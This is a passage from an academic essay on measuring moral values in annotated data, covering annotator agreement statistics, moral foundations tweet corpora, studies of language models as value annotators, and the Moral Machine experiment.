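| Being able to buy organic food | Wealth | 6% | 61% |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline | 84% | 13% |
| Customer service | Social justice | 61% | 7% |

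Some of these gaps may exaggerate the disagreement. Most of the British chose freedom for travelling, but travelling can also serve pleasure, and participants who thought it served both almost equally still had to pick one. The answers for not following the crowd are harder to explain this way. Eighty-three per cent of the British matched it to freedom, compared with 1 per cent of the Brazilians. Freedom and self-discipline tend to conflict in Schwartz's theory, so if the difference doesn't come from the translation, annotators in the two countries would give this action labels from opposite sides of his circle.

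### A ride with a stranger

Hanel and colleagues recorded the links people already made between actions and values. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, tried to change such links. They use the term "value-instantiating belief" for a belief that an action serves or hinders a particular value. Someone who cares about nature will favour electric cars if she believes they are good for the environment and oppose them if she believes they are bad for it.

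The researchers first measured the values of 1,724 people, mostly Americans, and then ran three trials. In each trial, participants read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a choice, which presented the behaviour neutrally, as serving a value, or as hindering it. They then rated the behaviour and said whether they intended to do it.

| Choice and value | Version serving the value | Version hindering the value |
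|---|---|---|
| Hiring an immigrant (equality and justice) | He has met discrimination | A former employee accuses him of sexual harassment |
| Sharing a ride with a stranger (personal security) | Reviews call him extremely careful | He seems to have partied before the trip |
| Taking a training course (following rules) | The teacher wants trust and memorization | The teacher asks challenging questions |

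The weighted sum predicts what should happen. Each extra unit of weight on a value adds the action's score on that value to the verdict. If we plot people's attitudes against how much they care about the value, the slope of the line is therefore a rough estimate of the average score they give the action. A positive slope means that they think it serves the value, and a negative slope means that they think it hinders it. These are the slopes for attitudes:

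| Choice | Serving | Neutral | Hindering | Size of the effect (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 0.054 |
| Ride | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 | 0.019 |
| Course | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.010 |

In all three trials, people who cared more about equality and justice were keener to hire the man who had met discrimination and less keen to hire the man accused of harassment. This difference in slope between the versions accounted for about 5, 2 and 1 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in attitudes, and almost the same shares for intentions (partial eta squared of 0.058, 0.019 and 0.011). Ponizovskiy and colleagues call the first two effects large. By the usual benchmarks for this measure they are small to medium, though bigger than most effects of this kind in psychology.

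The descriptions changed the score but not the weight. The researchers measured everyone's values before anyone read a description and assigned the descriptions at random, so the three groups should have cared about equality, security and rules to the same degree. The neutral description of the ride said nothing specific about safety, yet the people who cared most about security disliked the ride about as much as those who read about the party. They apparently already believed that riding with strangers is dangerous.

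A defender of shared scores could object that the versions described different facts. A careful driver is safer than a tired one, and everyone might agree on how safe each is. Ponizovskiy and colleagues answer that they changed what the behaviour expressed without changing the behaviour itself. They borrow John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as the height of Everest, and facts that hold only because people agree on them, such as that a piece of paper is money. They also avoided statements that contradict each other across versions. For example, the same man can have met discrimination and also face an accusation.

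The answer fits immigration in general better than it fits the driver. Two people can score the same policy differently without either believing anything false, if one knows true stories about employers mistreating migrants and the other knows true stories about migrants committing crimes. But how safe a ride is doesn't depend on what people agree on. The experiment shows that people who give a value the same weight can reach opposite verdicts because they believe different things about an action, but not that they would score the action differently if they knew the same things about it.

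### Whether relabelling the act saves the assumption

The defender can go further and adopt Duncker's argument. If lending to a widow and lending to a baker are different acts, then no two judges ever gave one act two scores. In the rival formula, observer i gives action a the score s_ik(a). The defender replaces this with s_k(a, m_i), where m_i is what the action means to observer i. The index has moved from the score to the description of the act. With invented scores for care, the change looks like this:

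| Act | Ancient judge | Modern judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling: charging interest | −3 | 1 |
| After relabelling: charging interest to someone in need | −3 | – |
| After relabelling: taking a share of a business's profit | – | 1 |

Relabelling removes the contradictions only because it leaves each act with a single score. The scores are described as shared, but the two cultures never score the same item. Relabelling could remove any disagreement this way, just as we could fit any table of ratings by giving each judge a separate dimension.

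Relabelling is more than a trick if we can test it by giving the judges the missing details. For example, we can ask a modern banker how caring it is to charge a hungry neighbour interest on a sack of grain. If the banker also answers −3, the judges agree about the act, and the original item left out a fact that mattered. If the banker answers 1, they disagree about the same act. Brandt ran roughly this test in the bird case, and the disagreement remained.

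The philosopher David Velleman argues that communities construct their own repertoires of actions, and that people can't disagree about what may be done unless they agree on what there is to do. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo found that the Ilongot of the Philippines had nothing quite like a promise. When friends who had arranged to work with her failed to turn up, they spoke of gifts that might soothe her anger, not of broken commitments. On Velleman's view, an annotator who scores "breaks a promise" for loyalty has no Ilongot act to score. A review of his *Foundations for Moral Relativism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a similar example from the book, in which Russian speakers have two ordinary kinds of untruthfulness where English speakers have only lying.

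But Rosaldo and her friends could agree on a simpler description, that the friends had arranged to meet her and did not come. They seem to disagree about how to judge this, since she was outraged and they saw nothing to apologize for. Velleman could reply that the simpler description leaves out what each side thought it was doing. But then the two sides would have no common action to score, so his argument would not support shared scores.

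Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law raises a different problem for relabelling. We can add the purpose of a loan to an item without evaluating anything, but if we replace "laughs loudly" with "laughs vulgarly" or "laughs spontaneously", we do part of the scoring ourselves. Short items also leave readers to supply plain facts. An annotator who reads only "he charged her interest" has to imagine the borrower, and will probably score the item differently if she pictures a widow than if she pictures a baker.

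## What disagreement among annotators shows

Two annotators who picture different borrowers may label the same item differently. Most teams that label values therefore give each item to several people and report how well they agree. What these figures show about shared scores depends on how a team measures agreement and what it asks annotators to judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose Carol and Dan each mark 100 actions as fair or unfair and give the same label to 80 of them. They would agree on many actions even if they labelled at random, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that we would expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

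κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If Carol and Dan each call 50 actions unfair, they would agree half the time by chance, so their 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The table adds two cases with the same percentage agreement.

| Carol calls unfair | Dan calls unfair | Both call unfair | Only one calls unfair | Kappa |
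|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 0.49 |

Kappa falls in the second row because two people who nearly always write "fair" would often agree by chance. In the third row, Dan labels unfair all the actions that Carol labels unfair, and 20 others. He may rank the actions exactly as Carol does but be stricter, as Judge C was. In the first row, each of them labels unfair ten actions that the other labels fair. Different thresholds on a shared ranking could not produce that pattern, so either some labels are mistakes or their scores differ. Yet kappa is higher in the first row than in the third, so kappa alone doesn't establish whether two people share scores.

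Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It compares observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

Suppose Carol, Dan and Ruth label four actions as cruel or not cruel, and each action gets labels from only two of them. The two labels differ for one of the four actions, so D_o is 0.25. Three of the eight labels are "cruel" and five are "not cruel", so 15 of the 28 possible pairs of labels differ, and D_e is about 0.54. Alpha is then about 0.53. For ratings on a scale, researchers can weight a gap between 1 and 5 more heavily than a gap between 1 and 2 when they calculate alpha.

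### Reading a text and judging an action

Most value-labeled datasets consist of texts, and annotators label what the writer expresses. If a tweet reads "The mayor betrayed this city", the right label is betrayal, because the writer accuses the mayor of disloyalty. Two annotators can agree on this label even if one of them thinks the mayor did nothing wrong. They are using "betrayal" in what Hare called the inverted-commas sense, to report the writer's judgment without endorsing it. Their agreement shows that they both understand the writer, but they could still give the mayor different scores for loyalty.

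Disagreement about texts is also indirect evidence. One annotator may have missed a joke, or a tweet may be too short for anyone to tell what its writer meant. But annotators also draw on their own idea of a value to recognize it in a text. If a tweet calls a polluted river a disgrace, an annotator who thinks pollution defiles nature may find an appeal to purity in it, while one who associates purity with sex and religion may not.

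*That is Unacceptable* (2025) is a study of "canceling", in which people publicly shame or boycott someone. Annotators' agreement (alpha) was 0.501 on the stance a text takes and 0.222 on whether the text is acceptable. We would expect this gap if people find it easier to agree on where a writer stands than on how to judge what the writer has said. The comparison is rough because the two questions have different sets of answers, but it suggests that agreement about texts may overstate how well people would agree about actions.

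### The moral foundations corpora

The best-known collection of this kind is the *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020). It contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy, the #MeToo movement and the 2016 American election. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet for the virtue and vice of each moral foundation (such as care and harm, or purity and degradation) or marked it as non-moral.

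Kappa was low for all ten categories, partly because each is rare. Hoover and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted kappa that ignores how common the labels are, and found agreement reasonably high by this measure. With two possible labels, the adjusted kappa equals 2 × p_o − 1, so all three rows of Carol and Dan's table would get 0.60. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes the adjusted values as relatively medium and takes them as a sign that the task is subjective. A drawback of the adjustment is that it counts easy agreement in full. Annotators will agree that a tweet complaining about a late train doesn't mention purity, but this is little evidence that they understand purity in the same way.

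Hoover and colleagues did not try to maximize agreement among their annotators, warning that too much emphasis on it would suppress "the natural variability of moral sentiment". The annotators trained together and at first discussed their disagreements, sometimes changing labels afterwards. The researchers asked them to be consistent, but not to adopt shortcuts that would make them agree with others against their own judgment.

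The annotators were also alike in ways that could raise agreement. All 13 in the study by Hoover and colleagues were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. High agreement within this group would not show that conservatives find the same values in the same tweets.

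The final label also depends on the rule for combining annotators' answers. Suppose one of four annotators finds purity in a tweet. Hoover and colleagues count a value as present if at least half the annotators chose it, so the tweet would not count as purity. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counts a value as present if at least one annotator chose it, so the tweet would count as purity.

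Two later corpora extended the method. A 2022 corpus of comments from the discussion site Reddit split fairness into equality and proportionality, and added a label for thin morality, where a writer approves or condemns without appealing to a particular foundation. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024) labelled 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo for *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*. Although the categories were the same for every topic, agreement varied widely, with a kappa of 0.92 for posts about protecting animals and 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. Cao and colleagues suggest that some topics are more openly moral than others. Their three annotators discussed the posts they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. If the kappas were calculated from labels revised in those discussions, they overstate how well the annotators agreed on their own.

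### A personal threshold or a personal reading

Annotators may disagree because some use a label more readily or because they find the value in different texts, and agreement statistics don't distinguish between these causes. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tried to separate them in the Twitter corpus in *Learning Moral Diversity*. They count 23 annotators, while Hoover and colleagues counted 13. Agreement was low to moderate for every foundation, and clearly lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

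They trained three programs to predict which label (virtue, vice or absent) a particular annotator gave to a particular tweet. All three start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that turns each tweet into a list of numbers.

- The first program has no information about the annotator, so it makes the same prediction for everyone.
- The second gives each annotator a personal threshold. It learns three numbers per annotator, which make each of the three labels more or less likely by the same factor on every tweet.
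- The third gives each annotator a personal reading. It learns a separate set of weights for each annotator on 256 features of the text, so it can predict that one annotator finds purity in tweets about sex and another in tweets about pollution.

In symbols, if l_i stands for the second program's common scores for tweet i and z_i for the third program's list of 256 features, the programs calculate annotator j's scores for the three labels as follows:

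personal threshold: l_i + b_j

personal reading: W_j × z_i + b_j

In the second program, an annotator who is quick to say "purity" still ranks tweets in the same order as everyone else by the odds of purity. In the third, the order can differ because each annotator j has their own weights W_j. The annotator's overall tendency to say "purity" resembles the rater effect in the earlier breakdown of ratings, and the annotator-specific weights resemble the interaction between rater and item.

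The researchers measured success by F1, which combines the share of a program's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. They averaged F1 over the three labels, and a perfect score is 100.

| Foundation | No annotator information | Personal threshold | Personal reading | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
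| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The average for the personal threshold is the one that Ren and colleagues report, although the five figures above it average 66.6.

The programs made these predictions for tweets they had not seen in training. Nobody can predict a slip of attention, so at least part of the disagreement must come from stable differences between annotators. A personal threshold accounts for about four of the ten points gained. Counting how often each annotator used each label worked about as well as learning the thresholds, so these four points may reflect little more than some people using a label more often. Such differences are compatible with shared scores. The other six points came from letting the program read the text differently for each annotator,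 which we would expect under the rival formula with its personal scores.

Ren and colleagues note that authority, loyalty and purity gained more than care and fairness, and suggest that the first three are more ambiguous. But loyalty gained 7.9 points, barely more than the 7.7 for care, so the pattern comes mainly from authority and purity. Predictions for those two were also the worst to begin with, which left them the most room to improve.

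It may be too strong to call the last step a personal reading, because the annotators labelled different tweets. On average, each labelled about a seventh of the collection, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. About 14 per cent of the tweets about Hurricane Sandy are labelled degradation, compared with about 2 per cent of those about All Lives Matter. If an annotator saw only hurricane tweets, the program could improve its predictions for that person by learning how people in general label hurricane tweets. Part of the gain may therefore come from the topics rather than the annotators.

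Comparing annotators who saw similar tweets reduces this problem. In one such group, two annotators had similar learned thresholds for care, since both often marked harm and seldom marked care. Their thresholds for fairness were opposite, since one tended to omit the label and the other to apply it. This suggests that people are not uniformly strict or lenient across all values. But the comparison covers only the annotators' thresholds, not how they interpreted the tweets.

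Another result also points to the topics. Ren and colleagues had each program predict one combined label per tweet, averaging the predictions for all 23 annotators if the program made separate ones. The program with personal readings now did clearly worse than the other two. The researchers explain that this meant predicting what annotators would say about topics those annotators had never seen. If the program had learned each person's general understanding of purity, we might have expected it to carry over better to new topics.

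The third program also has far more capacity, learning 771 numbers per annotator for each foundation, or about 17,700 in all, compared with 69 for the thresholds. Testing on new tweets guards against memorization, but a larger program might also classify tweets more accurately for all annotators. None of the three programs has the extra capacity without the annotators' identities, so we can't tell how much capacity alone contributed.

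Finally, a stable personal reading does not necessarily come from a person's values. An annotator might have decided early on to mark every swear word as degradation. That habit would be personal and predictable, but it would not reflect what the annotator considers pure. Hoover and colleagues collected data on their annotators' politics and moral views, but Ren and colleagues did not have access to those data, so they couldn't check whether stable readings came from the annotators' values.

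### Whether annotators' values explain their labels

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, did collect such data, and on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, and each rated 40 English social media comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least three ratings from each of eight world regions. Participants then filled in the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

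The researchers sorted participants into six groups by how similar their questionnaire answers were. For each group, they divided the agreement among members by the agreement between members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. They calculated the same ratio for the eight regions.

The questionnaire roughly measures a person's weights, whereas a rating of offensiveness is closer to a verdict than to a score. Under the separation assumption, people who answer the questionnaire similarly should rate the comments similarly. This held clearly for only one of the six moral groups, where the ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders was 1.46. Four others were close to 1, at 1.05, 1.04, 1.00 and 0.97. In the group that endorsed the questionnaire's statements least, the ratio was 0.75, so its members agreed less with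 one another than with outsiders. Region predicted agreement more consistently, with ratios significantly above 1 in six of the eight regions, ranging from 1.15 to 1.36.

This counts somewhat against the idea that weights explain the disagreement, but the test is imprecise. Agreement was very low, between 0.07 and 0.18 within the moral groups and between 0.09 and 0.14 within regions, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Davani and colleagues had chosen half the comments because they were likely to divide people. Six groups are a crude summary of thousands of moral outlooks. One group agreed with nearly everything in the questionnaire, and some of its members may tend to agree with statements regardless of their content.

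Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups, such as transgender people or Muslims, and least about comments that a program had picked out for their moral language. They may agree that a comment is moralizing and still disagree about whether it insults anyone.

*That is Unacceptable* also grouped its annotators by their answers to a moral foundations questionnaire. The researchers found no significant relationship in this group between annotators' moral foundations and their other traits. A team that balances its annotators by age and sex may therefore not have balanced their moral views.

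### Texts that divide annotators

Some disagreements depend more on the text than on who reads it. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, give the example of someone who favours a multi-party system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator attributed this argument to universalism, and another attributed it to achievement and personal security. The first may have been thinking of a system that gives everyone an equal chance to be heard, and the second of a government that solves problems better. The argument mentions neither, so both annotators had to guess why its writer wants fresh ideas.

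Homayounirad and colleagues tried to predict which arguments would divide annotators in this way. They used a collection of 9,324 arguments, eight common values, and the four of 39 annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as divisive for a value if at least one of the four differed from the rest.

The researchers tried two ways of predicting whether annotators would disagree. The first predicted each annotator's labels and checked whether they differed. Its best version reached an F1 of 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. The second learned to predict disagreement directly from the text, and its best version reached 0.80. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers balanced the training data for the second approach by adding paraphrases, which they could not do for the first. Errors also add up in the first approach, because it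 has to predict four people's labels correctly to determine whether they differ.

The success of the direct approach shows that much of the disagreement is predictable without knowing anything about the annotators. But predicting disagreement doesn't reveal its cause, so this result doesn't settle whether the separation assumption holds. If the divisive arguments are merely vague, a few more words from the writer could bring the annotators together, just as stating the purpose of a loan might. But people could also divide predictably over a clear argument about abortion, because they disagree about what harms whom.

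### Ratings of actions

Psychologists have also built collections of actions or pictures for people to judge directly. For *Moral Foundations Vignettes*, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) wrote short descriptions of wrongdoing, each meant to violate only one moral foundation. Respondents rated how wrong each act was and said which kind of norm it violated. In one vignette, meant to be about loyalty, a man secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. A reader could also think that he was being fair to the other contestants.

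The researchers kept only vignettes that a clear majority assigned to the intended foundation. This makes sense for experimenters who need clear examples, and the results show that people can agree on the main value at stake in some actions. But we can't infer from the finished set how often people would agree about actions in general, because the researchers excluded the contested ones. A clear majority can also hide a political divide, which only a breakdown of responses by politics would reveal. If 80 per cent of respondents call an act disloyal, the others may be careless readers of every outlook, or they may include most of the conservatives in a largely liberal sample.

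*The Socio-Moral Image Database* (Crone, Bode and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 2,941 photographs for moral content and relevance to the five foundations. An experimenter who wants a picture of harm can choose one with a suitable average rating even if, as with Judges A and B, hardly any rater gave that score.

In a more recent study, *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) test ways of making language models comply with organizational values such as privacy, integrity and innovation. Two people who work in mid-sized or large organizations read 60 responses that language models had written to workplace dilemmas. For each relevant value, they decided whether the proposed action complied with it, violated it or was unclear. The researchers instructed them to judge what the response proposed to do rather than the values it mentioned, and to use the supplied definition of each value,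 "not your own everyday meaning of the word".

The two annotators gave the same label in 76.6 per cent of 248 cases, but kappa was only 0.25 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.40). About 80 per cent of all labels were "complies", so chance would have produced about 69 per cent agreement. The researchers had chosen some of the dilemmas because their methods gave different results on them, which may have made the sample harder than usual.

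In principle, both annotators had the same standard here, but they still often disagreed about whether an action met it. In one dilemma, a manager wants to let an intern build a new algorithm with sensitive customer data, and a response advises talking to the privacy team first. Someone could say this upholds innovation because the project can go ahead safely, or that it does nothing for innovation because it only adds a check. A definition has to be very detailed to settle such cases.

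People can also disagree about whether a value is relevant. Mittal and colleagues had a language model write dilemmas in which the central decision was supposed to depend on one value. Two annotators then read 20 of them and judged whether that value was relevant to the decision. They agreed on 15 and disagreed on the other five, which concerned competence, leadership, reliability, transparency and proactivity. In annotation schemes like that of DailyDilemmas, the question of relevance comes first, because a value that nobody lists can't receive a score.

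### Language models as annotators

Many teams now have language models do the labelling and ask people only to check the results. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 short Russian texts in this way, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two models proposed a label for each text. Then two people, working independently from a guide with definitions and examples, each chose the one value the text expressed most clearly.

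The two people chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts, with a kappa of 0.58. The models' label had the support of at least one person in 95 per cent of cases and of both in 61.1 per cent. Together, these figures give the following breakdown:

| What the two people chose | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the models' value | 611 |
| Only one chose the models' value | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
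| They chose two different other values | 37 |

When the two people agreed with each other, they nearly always agreed with the models too. At least one of them matched the models' label in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds. On average, each person matched the label 78 per cent of the time. Two people doing that independently would produce the same results the researchers found, with at least one matching in 95 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent. The two people disagreed on the 339 texts where only one of them matched the label, and reporting only the 95 per cent would count those texts as successes.

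Chetvergov and colleagues also selected the texts strictly. The two models labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on only about a third of them. From that third, the researchers took the 100 texts with the highest scores for each value. People would probably agree less often about texts not filtered for clarity.

The researchers then tested 20 other runs of language models on the same texts. On average, the runs matched the reference label 68 per cent of the time, and about half of their errors went to a neighbouring value on Schwartz's circle. Many errors ran in one direction. The models labelled universalism texts as benevolence in 29.5 per cent of cases but benevolence texts as universalism in only 2.9 per cent, so they could treat a demand for equal access as charity. Errors also varied by model. One labelled 71 per cent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, and another labelled 66 per cent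 of the stimulation texts as hedonism. As with human annotators, the two models may interpret these values differently, or each may use one label too freely.

Two annotators reached much higher agreement in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), with a kappa of 0.81. The annotators read 240 texts in which a language model gave advice or reasoned about what to advise. They labelled each of Schwartz's ten values as absent, favoured, opposed, or present but treated neutrally. For the simpler question of whether a value was present, the paper gives a kappa of 0.75 in one place and 0.81 in another. A language model doing the same task reached a kappa of 0.62 with labels two people had settled on together.

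Several features of the study could have raised agreement. The researchers repeatedly compared people's labels with the model's and revised its definitions to reduce the differences. The final definition of benevolence covers only advice that clearly puts a particular close person's welfare first, and excludes general kindness, compromise and polite communication. The model is also instructed to include a value only if it is at least 80 per cent certain that the value is a main reason for the advice. Annotators who follow rules like these no longer have to decide many of the borderline cases.

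The material probably helped too, because language models tend to spell out their reasons, which leaves a reader of their advice less to guess than a reader of a tweet. Chetvergov and colleagues also made their annotators choose one value even when a text fitted two almost equally well, while Rakshit and colleagues let theirs record both. The difference between the two kappas, 0.58 and 0.81, therefore doesn't show that one pair of annotators understood Schwartz's values better than the other.

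A strict definition can make annotators agree by changing what they are labeling, as the rule about suffering did for cruelty. Suppose a model advises a student to break bad news gently to a flatmate she hardly knows. Most people would see kindness in that advice, but annotators who follow the strict definition of benevolence will agree that it contains none. Someone told only that the advice "lacks benevolence" will probably misunderstand what the label means.

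Agreement between models should be interpreted with the same caution. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, the main judging model agreed with the two people at kappas of 0.40 and 0.43, which was higher than the agreement between the two people. When the two people agreed, the model gave the same answer as them in 90.5 per cent of cases. A second model, from a different company, had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with the same people but 0.71 with the first model. The models may have learned similar habits from similar training texts, or they may apply written definitions more consistently than people do.

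The two models also differed in strictness. The first scored between 61 and 64 per cent of the ordinary responses as complying with every relevant value, and the second scored between 44 and 47 per cent of the same responses that way. Both models' scores favoured the same method in all nine of the researchers' comparisons between methods, so most of the gap looks like a difference in threshold. But the measured rate of compliance still differs by about 17 points depending on which model does the scoring.

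## Scores that name the standard they apply

A team can still annotate actions when people disagree about what is fair, harmful or benevolent, but it has to change what it records. The table applies five proposals for doing this to the equal split of the envelope money, which Judge A rated 9 for fairness and Judge B rated 3. The scores in the second row start at 10 and drop by one point for every $10 that would have to change hands to meet the standard.

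| Proposal | Entry for the equal split |
|---|---|
| Record only plain features | Adam: 8 hours, $50. Bill: 3 hours, $50, lower income |
| Name the standard | Fair by equal shares: 10. Fair by need: 9. Fair by hours: 7.7 |
| Keep every annotator's score | Fairness: 9 from Judge A, 3 from Judge B |
| Learn one set of scores for a society | Second fairest of the three divisions |
| Correlate approval with people's values | No link with fairness, if A's and B's standards are equally common |

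### Hours, dollars and injuries

The most cautious proposal leaves out value words and records only what can be checked against a clock, a payslip or a hospital record. This requires separating plain facts from everything else. Anscombe (1958) argued in *On Brute Facts* that facts are plain, or "brute", only relative to some other description. Suppose she orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them. In normal circumstances, her owing him money consists only in these facts, so they are brute relative to the debt. But "the grocer supplied potatoes" rests on a more basic fact, that he carried them to her house and left them there. Leaving them would not count as supplying them if he had arranged for someone else to take them away again, and nobody could list every such exception in advance.

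"Adam worked 8 hours", like "the grocer supplied potatoes", rests on other facts, in this case where Adam sat and what he did with his hands. If he spent half the time on the phone, an annotator choosing between 8 hours and 4 is deciding whether phone calls count as work.

Anscombe added that a debt presupposes an institution, here buying and selling. If the employer had advertised an hourly wage, the hours would settle what he owes Adam in much the same way. But Carol and Dan are arguing about what would be fair, and Sparks, in *Anscombe’s Relative Bruteness*, doubts that convention supports conclusions about what is just in the way it supports conclusions about what someone owes. Sparks also reads ethical theories as claims about which facts are brute relative to which. On this reading, someone who thinks fairness depends on need would start with the two men's bills, while someone who thinks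 it depends on contribution would start with the timesheet, so their lists of plain features would differ before either scored anything.

The Moral Machine shows how much the list can matter. In this online game, a self-driving car's brakes fail and players choose which of two groups it should spare. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions by nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the elderly. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly.

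Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that players had no good way to ask for equal treatment. When people had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When other people could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent did. People may have liked this option because it didn't mention killing, so in a second study the researchers reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. This time 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender.

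Listing a feature doesn't force players to use it. A player who doesn't care about gender can decide on other grounds and give it zero weight. But if two groups differ only in gender, the player has to pick one, and a slight leaning can then look like a considered preference.

Other researchers have drawn up different lists for the same game. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* analyses the answers of 51,122 players and leaves out status, gender and fitness, because the ethical theories it tests don't distinguish between people on those grounds. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* groups pregnant women with executives as characters of higher perceived "social value", which is hardly a plain feature, and contrasts them with criminals.

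A team could let the public choose the features, but people can take a feature into account and be wrong to do so. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues designed driving dilemmas to find out which factors people treat as relevant, and age was one of them. The German ethics commission on automated driving, however, rejected any distinction by age.

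So selecting features does apply values. The best reply is that the selection doesn't make any entry false, as Nagel said of the choice of research topics, and that a team can always add what it left out. If a critic asks about Bill's rent, someone can look it up without changing the recorded hours.

This answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how fair the split is. Weighting the features doesn't help either. If Carol gives every dollar paid to Adam the same weight, her score rises or falls steadily with his pay, so the best division gives him all $100 or nothing. To prefer $50 or $73, she needs a standard, in the form of a rule about how far his pay is from a target.

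The proposal keeps the first three premises of the separation assumption, but only for quantities such as hours and dollars. People mean the same thing by these words, the facts determine the numbers, and annotators can read the numbers without drawing on their own values. The proposal drops the fourth premise, that the remaining disagreement comes from the weights people assign, because people can also disagree about which rule to apply to the numbers.

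### Fair by hours

A team can put the rule into the label, as in "fair by hours: 7.7". Carol and Dan can accept every such label and still disagree about which one measures fairness and how much fairness matters.

We can separate these two disagreements by giving each person an extra set of numbers. Let s_t(a) be how well action a meets standard t, and let q_it be the share of standard t in person i's idea of fairness. Each person's shares add up to 1.

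fairness_i(a) = Σ_t q_it × s_t(a)

Person i then multiplies the result by her weight on fairness, as before. The scores s_t(a) have no index for the person, so they are the same for everyone. Carol's share for pay by hours is 1 and Dan's share for equal shares is 1, and both can give fairness a weight of 2. If Dan convinces Carol that equal shares are fair, her shares for the two standards change but her weight on fairness stays at 2. When we split fairness into separate dimensions, the same change of mind looked as if she had given up one value and adopted another.

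Verdicts alone won't reveal the shares, so a researcher also has to ask how fair each division is.

Somebody still has to choose which standards to list and how precisely to define them, and that choice is open to all the disputes that naming a standard removes from the scores. If a definition is loose, annotators can also disagree about the scores themselves. The two annotators in the study by Mittal and colleagues worked from written definitions of each value and still often disagreed about whether an action complied.

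A more serious difficulty is that the method works best with money. Annotators using the label "cruel by the standard of needless suffering" would still have to judge whether the parents who let their baby cry had a good enough reason.

One reply is that a label can name people instead of a rule. For example, anyone can check the label "cruel according to 12 of 40 parents in the same town" by asking the parents. This kind of label covers only cases that somebody has put to the people it names, but it doesn't require a definition of cruelty.

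This proposal keeps the first three premises if the standard is precise enough. It gives up the fourth, because people who accept every labelled score can still disagree about what is fair.

### Keeping every annotator's answer

Data perspectivists are computer scientists who want to preserve annotators' differing answers. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two versions in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Under weak perspectivism, a team collects many labels for each item and then reduces them to one, usually by a vote. Under strong perspectivism, the team keeps all the labels when it trains and tests a program. The simplest way to do this is to enter an item in the training data once for every label it received. If 30 annotators call the equal split fair and 10 call it unfair, the program learns from 30 "fair" copies and 10 "unfair"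 ones.

Basile and colleagues apply this beyond moral and political questions. They think no judgment is wholly objective or wholly subjective, and they cite low agreement among doctors, such as a kappa of 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that a single label favours whichever group supplied the most annotators. A full distribution at least shows that a minority exists, but its proportions still depend on whom the team recruited. Hardly any of Konow's American students can have chosen the equal split, whereas Cappelen and colleagues classed more than two in five of their Norwegian students as strict egalitarians. The tasks differed, but two teams recruiting at these two universities could easily publish very different distributions for the same division.

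Many collections also have too few labels per item. Most tweets in the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus have only three or four, according to Ren and colleagues. If one reader in five would find purity in a tweet, there is a 41 per cent chance that none of four randomly chosen annotators will. Adding more labels from the same kind of people doesn't solve the problem. Homayounirad and colleagues note that all the annotators they drew on had a Western background.

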